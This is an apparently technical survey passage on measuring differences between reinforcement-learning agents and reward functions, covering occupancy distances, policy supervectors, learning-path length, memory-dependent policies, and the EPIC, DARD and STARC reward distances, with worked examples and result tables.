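Detecting the act by measuring a distance between distributions would take over 1,000 times as many episodes as watching for it directly. With a Gaussian kernel that compares whole episodes, the MMD between the agent and the reference policy is at most 0.00014, while the sampling error after 30,000 episodes is about 0.006. It would take about 50 million episodes to make the error as small as the difference. However, watching for the act directly requires the tester to recognise it as harmful.

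KL and chi-squared divergences exaggerate rare differences. If the reference policy also committed the act, but only once in a million episodes, total variation would still be about 0.0001, while the KL divergence from the agent to the reference policy would be 0.00036 and the chi-squared divergence 0.0098. But nobody can estimate the act's contribution to either divergence from recordings that do not contain the act.

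The act may still cause nearly all of the agent's harm. If an ordinary episode earns between 0 and 1 and the act lowers the reward by a million, the agent loses 100 per episode on average. This fits Foster and colleagues' first step, which bounds the loss by the range of the total reward times the probability of a difference, or about 1,000,000 × 0.0001. Judging whether a distance of 0.0001 is small enough therefore requires knowing how bad the worst outcome could be, which is information about the reward.

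Comparing two reward functions, by contrast, requires the value of each function on a set of transitions (combinations of a state, an action and the next state). It doesn't require running a trained policy. A task with 20 states and 4 actions has at most 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 transitions, so 1,600 values of each function cover every possible transition, including the harmful act, no matter how rarely an agent would commit it. But if the true reward exists only as human judgement, someone has to judge each of the 1,600 transitions.

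Large environments have too many transitions to list, so researchers have to compare the rewards on a sample. If they draw the sample from ordinary episodes, the harmful transition is as rare in the sample as it is in those episodes. They can add it deliberately only if they have thought of it. Even then, if they find that the proxy reward does not penalise the act, they learn only that training gave the agent no direct reason to avoid it. They still have to run the trained agent to find out how often it commits the act.

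## Comparing trained agents by the states they visit

Researchers can use an occupancy distance to train one agent to copy another, but they can also use it to compare trained agents, even ones produced by different algorithms. They usually compare trained agents by average return, and sometimes by the actions the agents would choose in the same states. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) gives small examples in which these comparisons are misleading.

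### Doorways and unreachable cells

Each example is a five-by-five grid in which an agent earns more reward by reaching a goal sooner. Kanervisto and colleagues wrote two fixed policies for each grid and ran each policy 10,000 times. They compared the policies by average return, the action chosen in each cell, and the share of time spent in each cell.

In one grid, two optimal policies take different routes to the goal. Their returns are equal, so comparing returns doesn't distinguish them, but they spend their time in different cells.

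In another grid, which has a doorway, the two policies choose almost the same actions, but only one gets through the doorway. If they differ in one of 20 open cells, for example, the action distance is only 5% of its maximum, although the agents spend most of their time in different places.

The last grid has cells that neither agent can reach, and the agents' policies differ only in those cells. The action distance is large even though the agents behave identically in every run. The distance between their state occupancy distributions is zero, apart from sampling error.

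Kanervisto and colleagues also made the environment increasingly random. Once every move was random, both agents visited each state equally often as one another, so the distance between their state distributions fell to zero. The action distance stayed the same because it depends only on the agents' rules for choosing actions.

They accept that action comparisons are useful in training but conclude that such comparisons cannot serve as a general measure of behaviour. But differences between agents' actions in unreachable cells can matter if somebody removes a wall, just as locking a door in the two-room building revealed a difference between two agents with equal occupancies. A tester who expects such changes has a reason to compare actions as well.

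### Policy supervectors

Counting visits is easy in a grid of 25 cells. The state of BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, consists of 24 numbers, and dividing the range of each into ten parts would give $10^{24}$ cells. Kanervisto and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from speaker recognition, which describes a voice by how it differs from a model of many voices. Their version describes an agent by how its states differ from those of all the agents together:

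1. Run every agent for a number of episodes and record the states.
2. Pool the states and fit a mixture of Gaussians to them. The mixture consists of overlapping clusters, each with a mean $\mu_k$, a spread $\Sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$.
3. For each agent, compute the average $E_k$ of its own states in each cluster. Move the cluster's mean towards that average, to $\hat\mu_k = \alpha_k E_k + (1-\alpha_k)\mu_k$, where $\alpha_k = n_k/(n_k+16)$ and $n_k$ is the number of the agent's states in the cluster.
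4. Join the adapted means into one long vector, the policy supervector, and compare agents $i$ and $j$ by

$$d(i,j) = \tfrac12\sum_k w_k\,(\hat\mu_k^i-\hat\mu_k^j)^\top\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(\hat\mu_k^i-\hat\mu_k^j).$$

If a cluster's pooled mean is 0 and an agent has 48 states there with an average of 2, then $\alpha_k = 0.75$ and the adapted mean is 1.5. With only 4 states and the same average, the adapted mean would be 0.4, so a small sample moves the mean only a little. The distance is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two adapted mixtures and, unlike KL, is symmetric.

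Because the method adapts only the means, it can miss large differences between agents. Suppose each room in the two-room building has its own cluster, far from the other, and all agents move the same way once inside a room. Agents A and B then have the same adapted means, so the distance between them is close to zero, although A spends 0.81 of its discounted time in room L and B spends 0.45. Agent C never enters room R, so it keeps the pooled mean there, and its distance from both A and B is also about zero. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that the method could adapt the weights and spreads too, but their distance formula requires these to stay fixed. The problem is probably milder when clusters overlap, because how often an agent visits each place then also affects the means.

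### A test on 1,500 policies

Kanervisto and colleagues trained three agents on each of five simulated control tasks with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved 100 versions of each agent during training. They recorded 200 episodes from every version, then computed the distances using random subsets of 10, 25, 50 or 100 episodes, drawing three subsets of each size. The table compares the supervectors with four other methods that use only the states.

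| Method | How it compares two agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervectors, 64 clusters | By their adapted means | Stable even with few episodes |
| Single Gaussian | Fits one Gaussian to each agent's states and adds the KL divergences in both directions | Correlated with return differences, but needed many episodes to become stable |
| Discretisation | Divides each number's range into ten parts and computes total variation | Stable, but ran out of 64 gigabytes of memory on BipedalWalker |
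| Discriminator | Trains a network to separate each agent's states from all the others' | Similar to the single Gaussian |
| Trajectory encoder | Compresses each episode into a list of numbers and compares the lists | Performed poorly and took four days on BipedalWalker |

Nobody knows the true distance between two of these agents, so the researchers judged the methods indirectly, by checking whether the distances correlated with differences in average return and whether a method gave similar answers when repeated with new samples. Neither check is strong. The first doesn't reward a method for separating two agents that reach the goal by different routes, which was one of the reasons for comparing states. The second measured accuracy against the method's own answer from 100 episodes, so a method that misses the same difference every time would do well. The test is good evidence that supervectors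 are repeatable and practical for large numbers of agents, but weaker evidence that they measure the right thing.

A smaller experiment with behavioural cloning is more relevant to alignment because it compares agents with a trusted one, the expert. Kanervisto and colleagues recorded ten episodes from experts at landing a spacecraft and walking over obstacles, trained clones on them, and measured each clone's distance from the expert after every pass through the data. The distance tended to fall as the clone's return rose, but the average correlation was only −0.465 (standard deviation 0.297). A correlation of that size accounts for about 22% of the variation in return.

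### Between actions and returns

*Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines three distances between policies, each an average over states. The first compares the actions the policies choose in a state, the second compares the distributions of the next state, and the third compares the distributions of the return from that state onwards. Policies with the same actions have the same next-state distributions. If the reward depends only on the state, policies with the same next-state distributions also have the same expected returns. The reverse does not hold in either case, so the second and third comparisons each treat as the same some policies that the previous one distinguishes.

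Zhang and colleagues counted how many policies remain distinct in three small environments:

| Environment | All policies | Distinct by next states | Distinct by expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nchain | 19,683 | 81 | 63 |
| Upworld | 19,683 | 8,748 | 161 |
| Random | 243 | 108 | 82 |

In Upworld, 8,748 different behaviours have only 161 sets of expected returns, an average of about 54 behaviours per set. A designer who looked only at returns could not tell most of the behaviours apart. In Nchain, the two counts are close, so returns alone reveal most of the differences in behaviour.

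The next-state distance weights states by a distribution that the researcher chooses, so it is not an occupancy distance. In their gridworld tests, Zhang and colleagues gave every cell the same weight, so differences between agents in unreachable cells would count, as they do when comparing actions. They reused Kanervisto and colleagues' two-route and doorway grids, but not the grid with unreachable cells.

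The most useful distance depends on the purpose. Zhang and colleagues gave PPO's value network, which predicts returns, a summary of the current policy, and trained the summaries so that the distances between them matched one of the three policy distances. The return distance gave the best results of the three on all six control tasks. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 3,935 with the return distance, 3,750 with the next-state distance, 3,341 with the action distance and 2,621 with ordinary PPO. The gap of 185 between the best two is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

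An earlier version, *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (2022), also used the distances to make agents explore by becoming different from their predecessors. The next-state distance worked best for this, but the paper concludes that no single distance is best for every problem. Only the return distance requires a reward function, so designers cannot use it when the true reward is unknown.

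### Learning as a path

A distance between policies can also show how an agent changes during training. Kanervisto and colleagues mapped roughly 30,000 saved policies from four training algorithms. Two evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to policies and keep the good ones, covered wide areas. PPO, which limits how much a policy can change in one update, left narrow trails. Loosening this limit tended to increase the total distance an agent travelled.

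Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Exploration in RL*, turned the length of such a path into a measure of how directly an algorithm learns. If training produces state-action occupancies $\rho_0, \rho_1, \dots, \rho_N$, and the last one is optimal, the effort of sequential learning is

$$\mathrm{ESL} = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} W_1(\rho_k,\rho_{k+1})}{W_1(\rho_0,\rho_N)}.$$

The first measure equals 1 if the agent goes straight to the optimal policy. The second, the optimal movement ratio, is the share of the path's length made up of updates that bring the agent closer to the optimal policy.

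In the two-room building, let the reward be 1 in room L, so that always going left is optimal. Suppose an agent's probability of going left starts at 0.5 and changes to 0.8, then 0.6, then 1. The Wasserstein distance between two policies in this building is proportional to the difference in these probabilities. The path has length 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the direct distance is 0.5, so the ESL is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The steps toward the optimal policy add up to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the optimal movement ratio is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

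Nkhumise and colleagues ran several algorithms 40 times each on a five-by-five grid with frequent rewards, with and without randomness in the agent's movements. SAC and DQN train neural networks, while UCRL2 and PSRL build an explicit model of the environment. The ESL values for the runs with random movement include only those that reached an optimal policy.

| Algorithm | ESL, no randomness | Updates, no randomness | ESL, random movement | Runs reaching the optimum, random movement |
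|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 9.3 | 980 | 445 | 92% |
| DQN | 12.4 | 161 | 458 | 24% |
| PSRL | 23.2 | 34 | 55 | 92% |
| UCRL2 | 47.2 | 61 | 198 | 32% |

Without randomness, PSRL needed the fewest updates, but its path relative to the direct distance was 2.5 times as long as SAC's. With random movement, PSRL had by far the most direct path of the four. Counting updates alone would not have revealed either result. But an agent adds nothing to its path while its policy stays the same, and the lowest ESL without randomness, 6.3, belonged to a simple learner that explored entirely at random and kept almost the same policy for long periods before it improved.

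Sampling error can also lengthen the path, because every update adds some error to the total even if the policy has not changed. Nkhumise and colleagues' bound on this error grows in proportion to the number of updates. On Mountain Car, a task with continuous states, SAC and DDPG each made more than 22,000 updates and had ESL values above 1,600, with optimal movement ratios of about 0.5. Random errors alone would produce a long path with about half its length in the right direction. Nkhumise and colleagues interpret the ratio as a sign that the early updates were pure exploration. But the ratio rose sharply near the end of training, which random errors would not explain.

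Both measures need an optimal final policy, so interpreting them exactly requires knowing the true reward. They also assume that the agents have no memory, and occupancy does not capture memory.

### Two corridors

A hospital robot makes two deliveries a day from the same depot, each by either the east or the west corridor. Agent X flips a coin in the morning to choose a corridor and uses it all day. Agent Y flips a coin before each delivery. Agent Z flips a coin to choose the morning corridor and takes the other one in the afternoon.

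All three agents are equally likely to choose either corridor on every delivery. If the only recorded state is "at the depot", their state-action occupancies are identical. But X never uses both corridors in one day, Y does so on half of all days, and Z does so every day.

Now suppose that the east corridor passes through an infectious ward and the west corridor through a ward of vulnerable patients. Using either corridor all day is safe, but using both on the same day can spread disease. Only Z creates this risk, because it uses both corridors every day while X uses one. Every occupancy distance between them is still zero, regardless of the kernel or ground metric, and collecting more data would not change this. Equal occupancy guarantees equal returns only if the reward depends on just the current state and action, whereas this harm depends on a combination of two deliveries.

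This happens because, by Laroche and colleagues' result, every policy with memory has the same occupancy as some memoryless policy. For both X and Z, that policy is agent Y. In *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023) note that textbooks had reported the result for countable states and actions for decades, and they extend it to continuous ones. They also find exceptions when the expected number of visits is infinite, which cannot happen with a discount factor below 1.

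Besides robots that remember earlier events, the result covers ensembles of policies and policies that change while in use, both of which Laroche and colleagues mention. Abbeel and Ng's imitation method can produce an ensemble, since it may draw one policy at random at the start of each run. Such a learner could stay in the left lane throughout some runs and in the right lane throughout others. It would match the average lane features of an expert who uses both lanes in every run, but no single run would resemble the expert's.

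Sometimes the designer wants an agent with memory. If the robot's job were to inspect both corridors every day, Z would always succeed and the memoryless Y would fail half the time. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) studies this kind of goal, in which an agent should spread its visits as evenly as possible within a single run. It proves that memoryless policies generally fall short of the best policy with memory, and that finding that best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

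### Comparing whole episodes

One remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. If the afternoon state includes the morning's corridor, the three agents' occupancies differ, because after a morning in the east corridor X goes east with probability 1, Y with probability 0.5 and Z with probability 0. This works if the designer knows which part of the history matters. Recording the whole history quickly makes the number of states large, since a day with ten deliveries has 1,023 possible histories that could precede a delivery.

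*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) compares whole episodes instead. It reduces each episode to a summary, such as its final state, total reward or list of actions, and takes the Wasserstein distance between two agents' distributions of summaries. The choice of summary determines which differences between the agents count. The table gives the distance between X and Y, and between two agents that use both corridors every day in opposite orders. If the summary is the last corridor used, two days are 1 apart when their last corridors differ. If it is the number of deliveries through each corridor, the distance between two days is the sum of the differences in the two counts. If it is the full sequence of corridors, the distance is the number of deliveries on which the two days differ.

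| Summary of a day | X and Y | East then west, and west then east |
|---|---|---|
| Last corridor used | 0 | 1 |
| Number of deliveries through each corridor | 1 | 0 |
| Full sequence of corridors | 0.5 | 2 |

Only the full sequence separates both pairs. Pacchiano and colleagues show that when the summary is the number of visits to each state, the distance is at least as large as the total difference in average visits. The distance therefore detects every difference in undiscounted state occupancy, and also some that don't appear in occupancy, such as the one between X and Y.

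They used their distance to push an agent away from its earlier behaviour in two tasks where a barrier blocked the direct path to a goal. Of the methods they tried, only this one reached the goal in both tasks. They summarised behaviour in simple ways taken from earlier work: by the final position for a moving point, and by the rewards still to come at each step for a four-legged robot. Kanervisto and colleagues object that it is unclear how this choice affects the results.

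Comparing full sequences avoids having to choose a summary but needs far more data, because each episode is a single observation, and a 1,000-step episode of BipedalWalker contains 24,000 numbers. A more sensitive distance also produces more false alarms, such as when two robots make the same harmless deliveries in a different order.

Learning the summary from data is also difficult. The trajectory encoder was the only method in Kanervisto and colleagues' test that could preserve the order of states, but it was slow and performed poorly. They trained it by having a second network reconstruct each episode from the summary. That network also received the previous state at every step, so it could often predict the next state without using the summary, and training then didn't force the summary to describe the agent.

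Bisimulation metrics keep some information about order without comparing whole episodes. They measure how different two states are by what happens next:

$$d(s,t) = |R(s)-R(t)| + \gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s),\,P(\cdot\mid t)\big).$$

Here $P(\cdot\mid s)$ is the distribution of the next state under a given policy, and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance with $d$ as the ground metric. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are also close. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models. In this standard form, the metric requires a reward function and assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. It would therefore detect agent X's habit only if the state included the morning's corridor.

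## Comparing reward functions directly

Two agents with identical occupancies in the two-room building behaved differently when somebody locked a door, because their rewards differed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to find such differences in advance by comparing the reward functions themselves.

The first version of Gleave and colleagues' paper gives the example of a user who likes apricots, tolerates plums and hates durians. A shopping robot has learned a reward function that ranks apricots first, durians second and plums last. While the shop has apricots, the robot buys them, as a robot with the right reward function would. When the apricots run out, it buys durians. Gleave and colleagues say that a careful evaluation of the learned reward function before deployment should catch this error.

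Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward function with the rollout method, which means training an agent on it and measuring how much true reward the agent earns. This takes a long time, and the result can be misleading. A good reward function can fail because the training went badly, and a bad one can pass if the test leaves out the situations where its errors would change what the agent does.

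### Removing differences that do not matter

Two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still make the same behaviour best. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping, which designers use to make learning faster. To shape a reward, the designer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$ for every state, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$.

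Suppose the robot buys one fruit a day, its state is the last fruit it bought, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for an apricot, 0 for a plum and −1 for a durian. If durians are given a potential of 10 and the other fruits a potential of zero, buying a durian after an apricot gives a reward of −1 + 9 = 8, which looks like a serious mistake in the reward function. But the robot then loses 10 on its next purchase, whatever it buys. After discounting, this loss is 9, which cancels the 9 it gained, so apricots are still the best choice.

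The distance between two such functions should be zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that researchers therefore use a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero for functions with different values. Gleave and colleagues' pseudometric is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and takes three steps:

1. Choose a set of transitions on which to compare the two functions, called the coverage distribution, and distributions from which to draw states and actions at random.
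2. Remove any potential shaping by replacing the reward of each transition with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws.

3. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two functions' new values over the coverage distribution. The EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Doubling every reward doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

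The shaped reward of 8 shows how the second step works. If all three fruits are equally likely, the average shaped reward is −7 for a purchase after a durian, 3 after an apricot, and −1/3 overall. The formula gives 8 + 0.9 × (−7) − 3 − 0.9 × (−1/3) = −1, which is the original reward for a durian. The formula also recovers the original reward for every other purchase.

Let the robot's learned reward be 1 for apricots, 0 for durians and −1 for plums. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.5, so the EPIC distance is also 0.5. This reveals the error while the shop still has plenty of apricots, but it doesn't tell us how much harm the error will do. Compare a second robot, whose learned reward has apricots and plums the wrong way round:

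| Learned reward for apricot, plum, durian | EPIC distance | Loss per purchase, all fruit in stock | Loss per purchase, no apricots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The second robot normally buys the wrong fruit but makes the right choice during a shortage. In a fully stocked shop, the total variation distance between a robot's purchases and a trusted shopper's would be zero for the first robot and the maximum possible for the second. Whether this comparison is better than EPIC, which gives both robots the same distance, depends on how likely the apricots are to run out.

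Gleave and colleagues give a less artificial example on a three-by-three grid. Two reward functions have the same best route if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under one of them changes. The original route passes a cliff with a reward of −4, so a detour that lowers the total reward by 1 becomes worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27, even though agents trained on either would behave identically on the grid if they never slipped.

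A small EPIC distance also limits regret. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for reward functions $R_A$ and $R_B$. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$J_{R_A}(\pi_A) - J_{R_A}(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $K$ is large if either policy makes some transition much more often than it appears in the coverage distribution. The bound holds even in environments that nobody has tested, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions the policies make there. The return-gap bound from imitation learning, by contrast, applies only where somebody measured the occupancies.

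The constant is too large for the bound to be much use in practice. For example, a task might have 20 states, 4 actions and 1,600 possible transitions, all equally common in the coverage distribution, with a discount factor of 0.9 and every reward either 1 or −1. $K$ can then be 1,600, which makes the bound at least 256,000 times the EPIC distance. No policy in this task can have a regret above 20, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.00008. The case for using EPIC on real reward functions therefore rests mainly on experiments.

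### Two mazes

Gleave and colleagues' main experiment uses PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They used four methods to learn reward functions in one maze. Regression trains a network on the true reward's values, and preference learning trains it on comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two are versions of AIRL, the adversarial imitation method, which produces a reward function as well as a policy. The first version's reward depends only on the state, and the second's also depends on the action.

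They also handwrote a reward function, Mirage, to make the distance fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot, which is far from where the agent starts and on the other side of the wall. Near that spot, it gives more reward than at the goal.

They then trained new policies from scratch on each reward function, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives the average true return from the final version of the paper (closer to zero is better). It also gives the EPIC distance from the true reward for two coverage distributions, one from random moves and one from a mixture of random and expert moves.

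| Reward function | EPIC, random | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

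Among the four learned functions, those with small distances trained good policies in both mazes and those with large distances trained bad ones. The distances were computed using only transitions from the original maze, yet they also predicted success in the other maze.

The policy that AIRL had trained alongside its state-action reward did much better than new policies trained on that reward. In the original maze, its return was −5.05, slightly better than the average from training on the true reward. AIRL trains its policy to match the expert's occupancy, so anyone judging AIRL by that policy's behaviour would probably have concluded that it had worked. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable on the transitions this policy made but not on those a new policy makes while learning.

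The first version of the paper reported a result that makes a stronger case for EPIC. A policy trained from scratch on the state-action reward had a return of −6.91 in the original maze, close to the −5.99 from the true reward, but −28.5 in the changed maze. The reward's EPIC distance was 0.548 with random moves, over ten times that of either reward function that worked in both mazes. EPIC therefore detected a problem that the rollout test in the original maze missed. For the final version, Gleave and colleagues trained AIRL for about ten times as many steps and kept the best of five runs. New policies trained on its reward failed in both mazes, so although EPIC still detected the problem, a rollout test in the original maze would have detected it too.

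Mirage's measured distance from the true reward depends heavily on the coverage distribution. A random agent rarely reaches the misleading spot, so on its transitions Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any learned function did. On the expert's transitions, the distance was only 0.00005. On a mixture of the two, it was 0.397, because the expert moves took the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it away from the goal. Gleave and colleagues point out that no test of a reward function, including the rollout method, can reveal errors on transitions the test does not include.

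Poor coverage can also make a good reward function look bad. When Gleave and colleagues used only transitions from a tiny square that excluded the goal, the distance for the regression reward rose from 0.036 to 0.705. The AIRL state-action reward, which failed in both mazes, had a distance of 0.558.

EPIC needs little experience of the environment. In a simpler task, a quick version of it used 8,192 recorded steps to make 25 comparisons in 17 seconds. Training policies on the same reward functions would have taken more than four hours.

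### Rewards for impossible moves

In its second step, EPIC averages the reward over moves from a state to randomly drawn other states, and many of these moves are impossible. Gleave and colleagues did this deliberately, because a move that is impossible in training may be possible after the environment changes. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward function is never trained on such moves. If it was trained on data from a home robot, for example, the reward it gives for teleporting across a room is arbitrary, and EPIC includes it in the average.

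Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, draws the next state from a model of the environment instead:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state that could follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that could follow $s'$. The formula still cancels potential shaping, and DARD then uses the same correlation as EPIC. The last term can include a few impossible moves, because $S''$ is chosen to follow $s'$ and may not be reachable from $S'$. These moves are still much closer to real ones than teleporting is.

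Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, an arm reaches for a target. To check EPIC, they included a reward function that matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and returned random noise on impossible ones. The table gives each function's distance from the true reward, computed on transitions from random actions, and the average true return of policies trained on it.

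| Task | Reward function | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible moves | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

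On Reacher, EPIC ranked the preference reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward was, although the policy trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much as the one trained on the regression reward. DARD ranked the two correctly, both with an exact model of the environment and when Wulfe and colleagues replaced it with a learned one.

DARD's numbers are still hard to interpret on their own. A distance of 0.064 on Reacher corresponded to a failed policy, while 0.110 on Bouncing Balls corresponded to a policy that outperformed one trained on the true reward. A designer could therefore use DARD to choose between reward functions for one task, but could not set a single threshold for all tasks.

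DARD also works less well when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward. This is common in robotics, where each step is short and the reward often changes smoothly with distance from a goal. The differences DARD compares are then so small that errors in the learned reward can outweigh them. Because DARD uses a model of the current environment, it is also less robust than EPIC to changes in that environment. Wulfe and colleagues recommend it when the environment's response to actions is unlikely to change much.

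### Bounds in both directions

Neither EPIC nor DARD is guaranteed to be small when two reward functions are equivalent in practice. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) construct an environment where every action leads around the same loop of three states, so all policies earn the same return. DARD can still be positive there for two reward functions that differ only on impossible moves. They also prove that EPIC can be positive for two functions that rank all policies identically in every environment.

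They propose a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Remove potential shaping, along with any difference in how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, a reward of 1 for each is equivalent to 2 for one and 0 for the other.
2. Normalise. Divide each function by a measure of its overall size, such as the square root of the sum of its squared values.
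3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For the first step, a researcher can pick any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and compute its average return $V(s)$ from each state $s$. The new reward for an action in $s$ is its average reward, minus $V(s)$, plus $\gamma$ times the average of $V$ over the states the action can lead to.

STARC distances depend on the environment, which matters for the shopping robot. Suppose the apricots have run out. Under the true reward, a robot that picks plums and durians at random gets −0.5 per purchase on average, so the canonical rewards are 0.5 for plums and −0.5 for durians. Under the learned reward, which is −1 for plums and 0 for durians, they are the other way round. After normalising, the two functions are exact opposites. If the distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences, it runs from 0 to 2:

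| Fruit in stock | STARC distance from true reward | Loss per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Apricots, plums and durians | 1 | 0 |
| Apricots and plums | 0 | 0 |
| Plums and durians | 2 | 1 |

EPIC would give 0.5 each time if its coverage distribution still included all three fruits. STARC is more precise, but the designer has to know what will be in stock. The first row also shows that the STARC distance can be well above zero even when the learned reward leads to the right best policy. This is because STARC counts mistakes about any pair of policies, and the learned reward still wrongly ranks buying only durians above buying only plums.

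The STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Suppose training on $R_2$ replaces policy $\pi_1$ with policy $\pi_2$, which is at least as good under $R_2$. The loss under $R_1$, as a share of the range of returns possible under $R_1$, is at most $U$ times the STARC distance, for some constant $U$. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least $L$ times the distance, for another constant $L > 0$. The worst-case loss is therefore small exactly when the STARC distance is small. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both kinds of bound can differ from STARC only by constant factors. Their proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

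EPIC's bound instead measures the loss against the size of the individual rewards. Skalse and colleagues argue that this can hide a serious loss. With a potential of 10 on durians, the robot's individual rewards are as large as 10, but its choice of purchase changes the return by at most 2. A loss of 2 per purchase may then look small next to the rewards, even though it is the largest loss possible.

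STARC can also be described in terms of occupancy. Each policy's occupancy distribution is a point, and the distributions possible in an environment form a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and the best policy's point is the one farthest in that direction. Skalse and colleagues show that STARC measures, up to constant factors, the angle between two such directions within the shape. An occupancy distance instead measures how far apart two points are. Two very different directions can have the same farthest point if it is a sharp corner. The robot's reward and the true reward share a farthest point because both lead to buying apricots.

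Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances, including EPIC, DARD and several versions of STARC, on random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Measuring size and distance by the sum of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Keeping the first step of EPIC but measuring size and distance by the largest single value reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

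In larger environments, researchers have to estimate $V$ with a neural network, and the errors can be large. Skalse and colleagues compared Reacher's reward with four variations of it. The exact values in the table follow from the definition of the distance, assuming the random reward is unrelated to the original.

| Variation | Exact distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random potential shaping added | 0 | 0.90 |
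| Second, less important target added | Not known | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Every reward negated | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but a function equivalent to the original has an estimated distance of 0.90. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this happens because the estimate adds up absolute values, which makes all errors positive. That would not explain why the estimate for the negated reward was too low. Separate errors in the two functions would make them look less related than they are, pulling every estimate towards 1.41. All three estimates with known answers are consistent with this. Under either explanation, a designer who saw an estimate of 0.90 could not use STARC's upper bound to conclude that the reward was safe.

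### When only a person knows the true reward

All three distances require a true reward function that a computer can evaluate. EPIC's 17-second test used about 17 million reward values, which no person could supply. Gleave and colleagues suggest collecting a large set of human judgements once, training a reward function on it and comparing other functions with that one. Since EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, a function at distance 0.1 from the learned function is at most 0.1 farther from the true reward than the learned function is. Researchers would still have to find out how close the learned function is to the true reward.

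*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories, or of random mixtures of trajectories, with their ranking by return under a proposed reward function. If $P$ is the number of pairs ranked the same way and $Q$ the number ranked the opposite way, the coefficient is $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$ when there are no ties. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential shaping does not affect it as long as all the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states.

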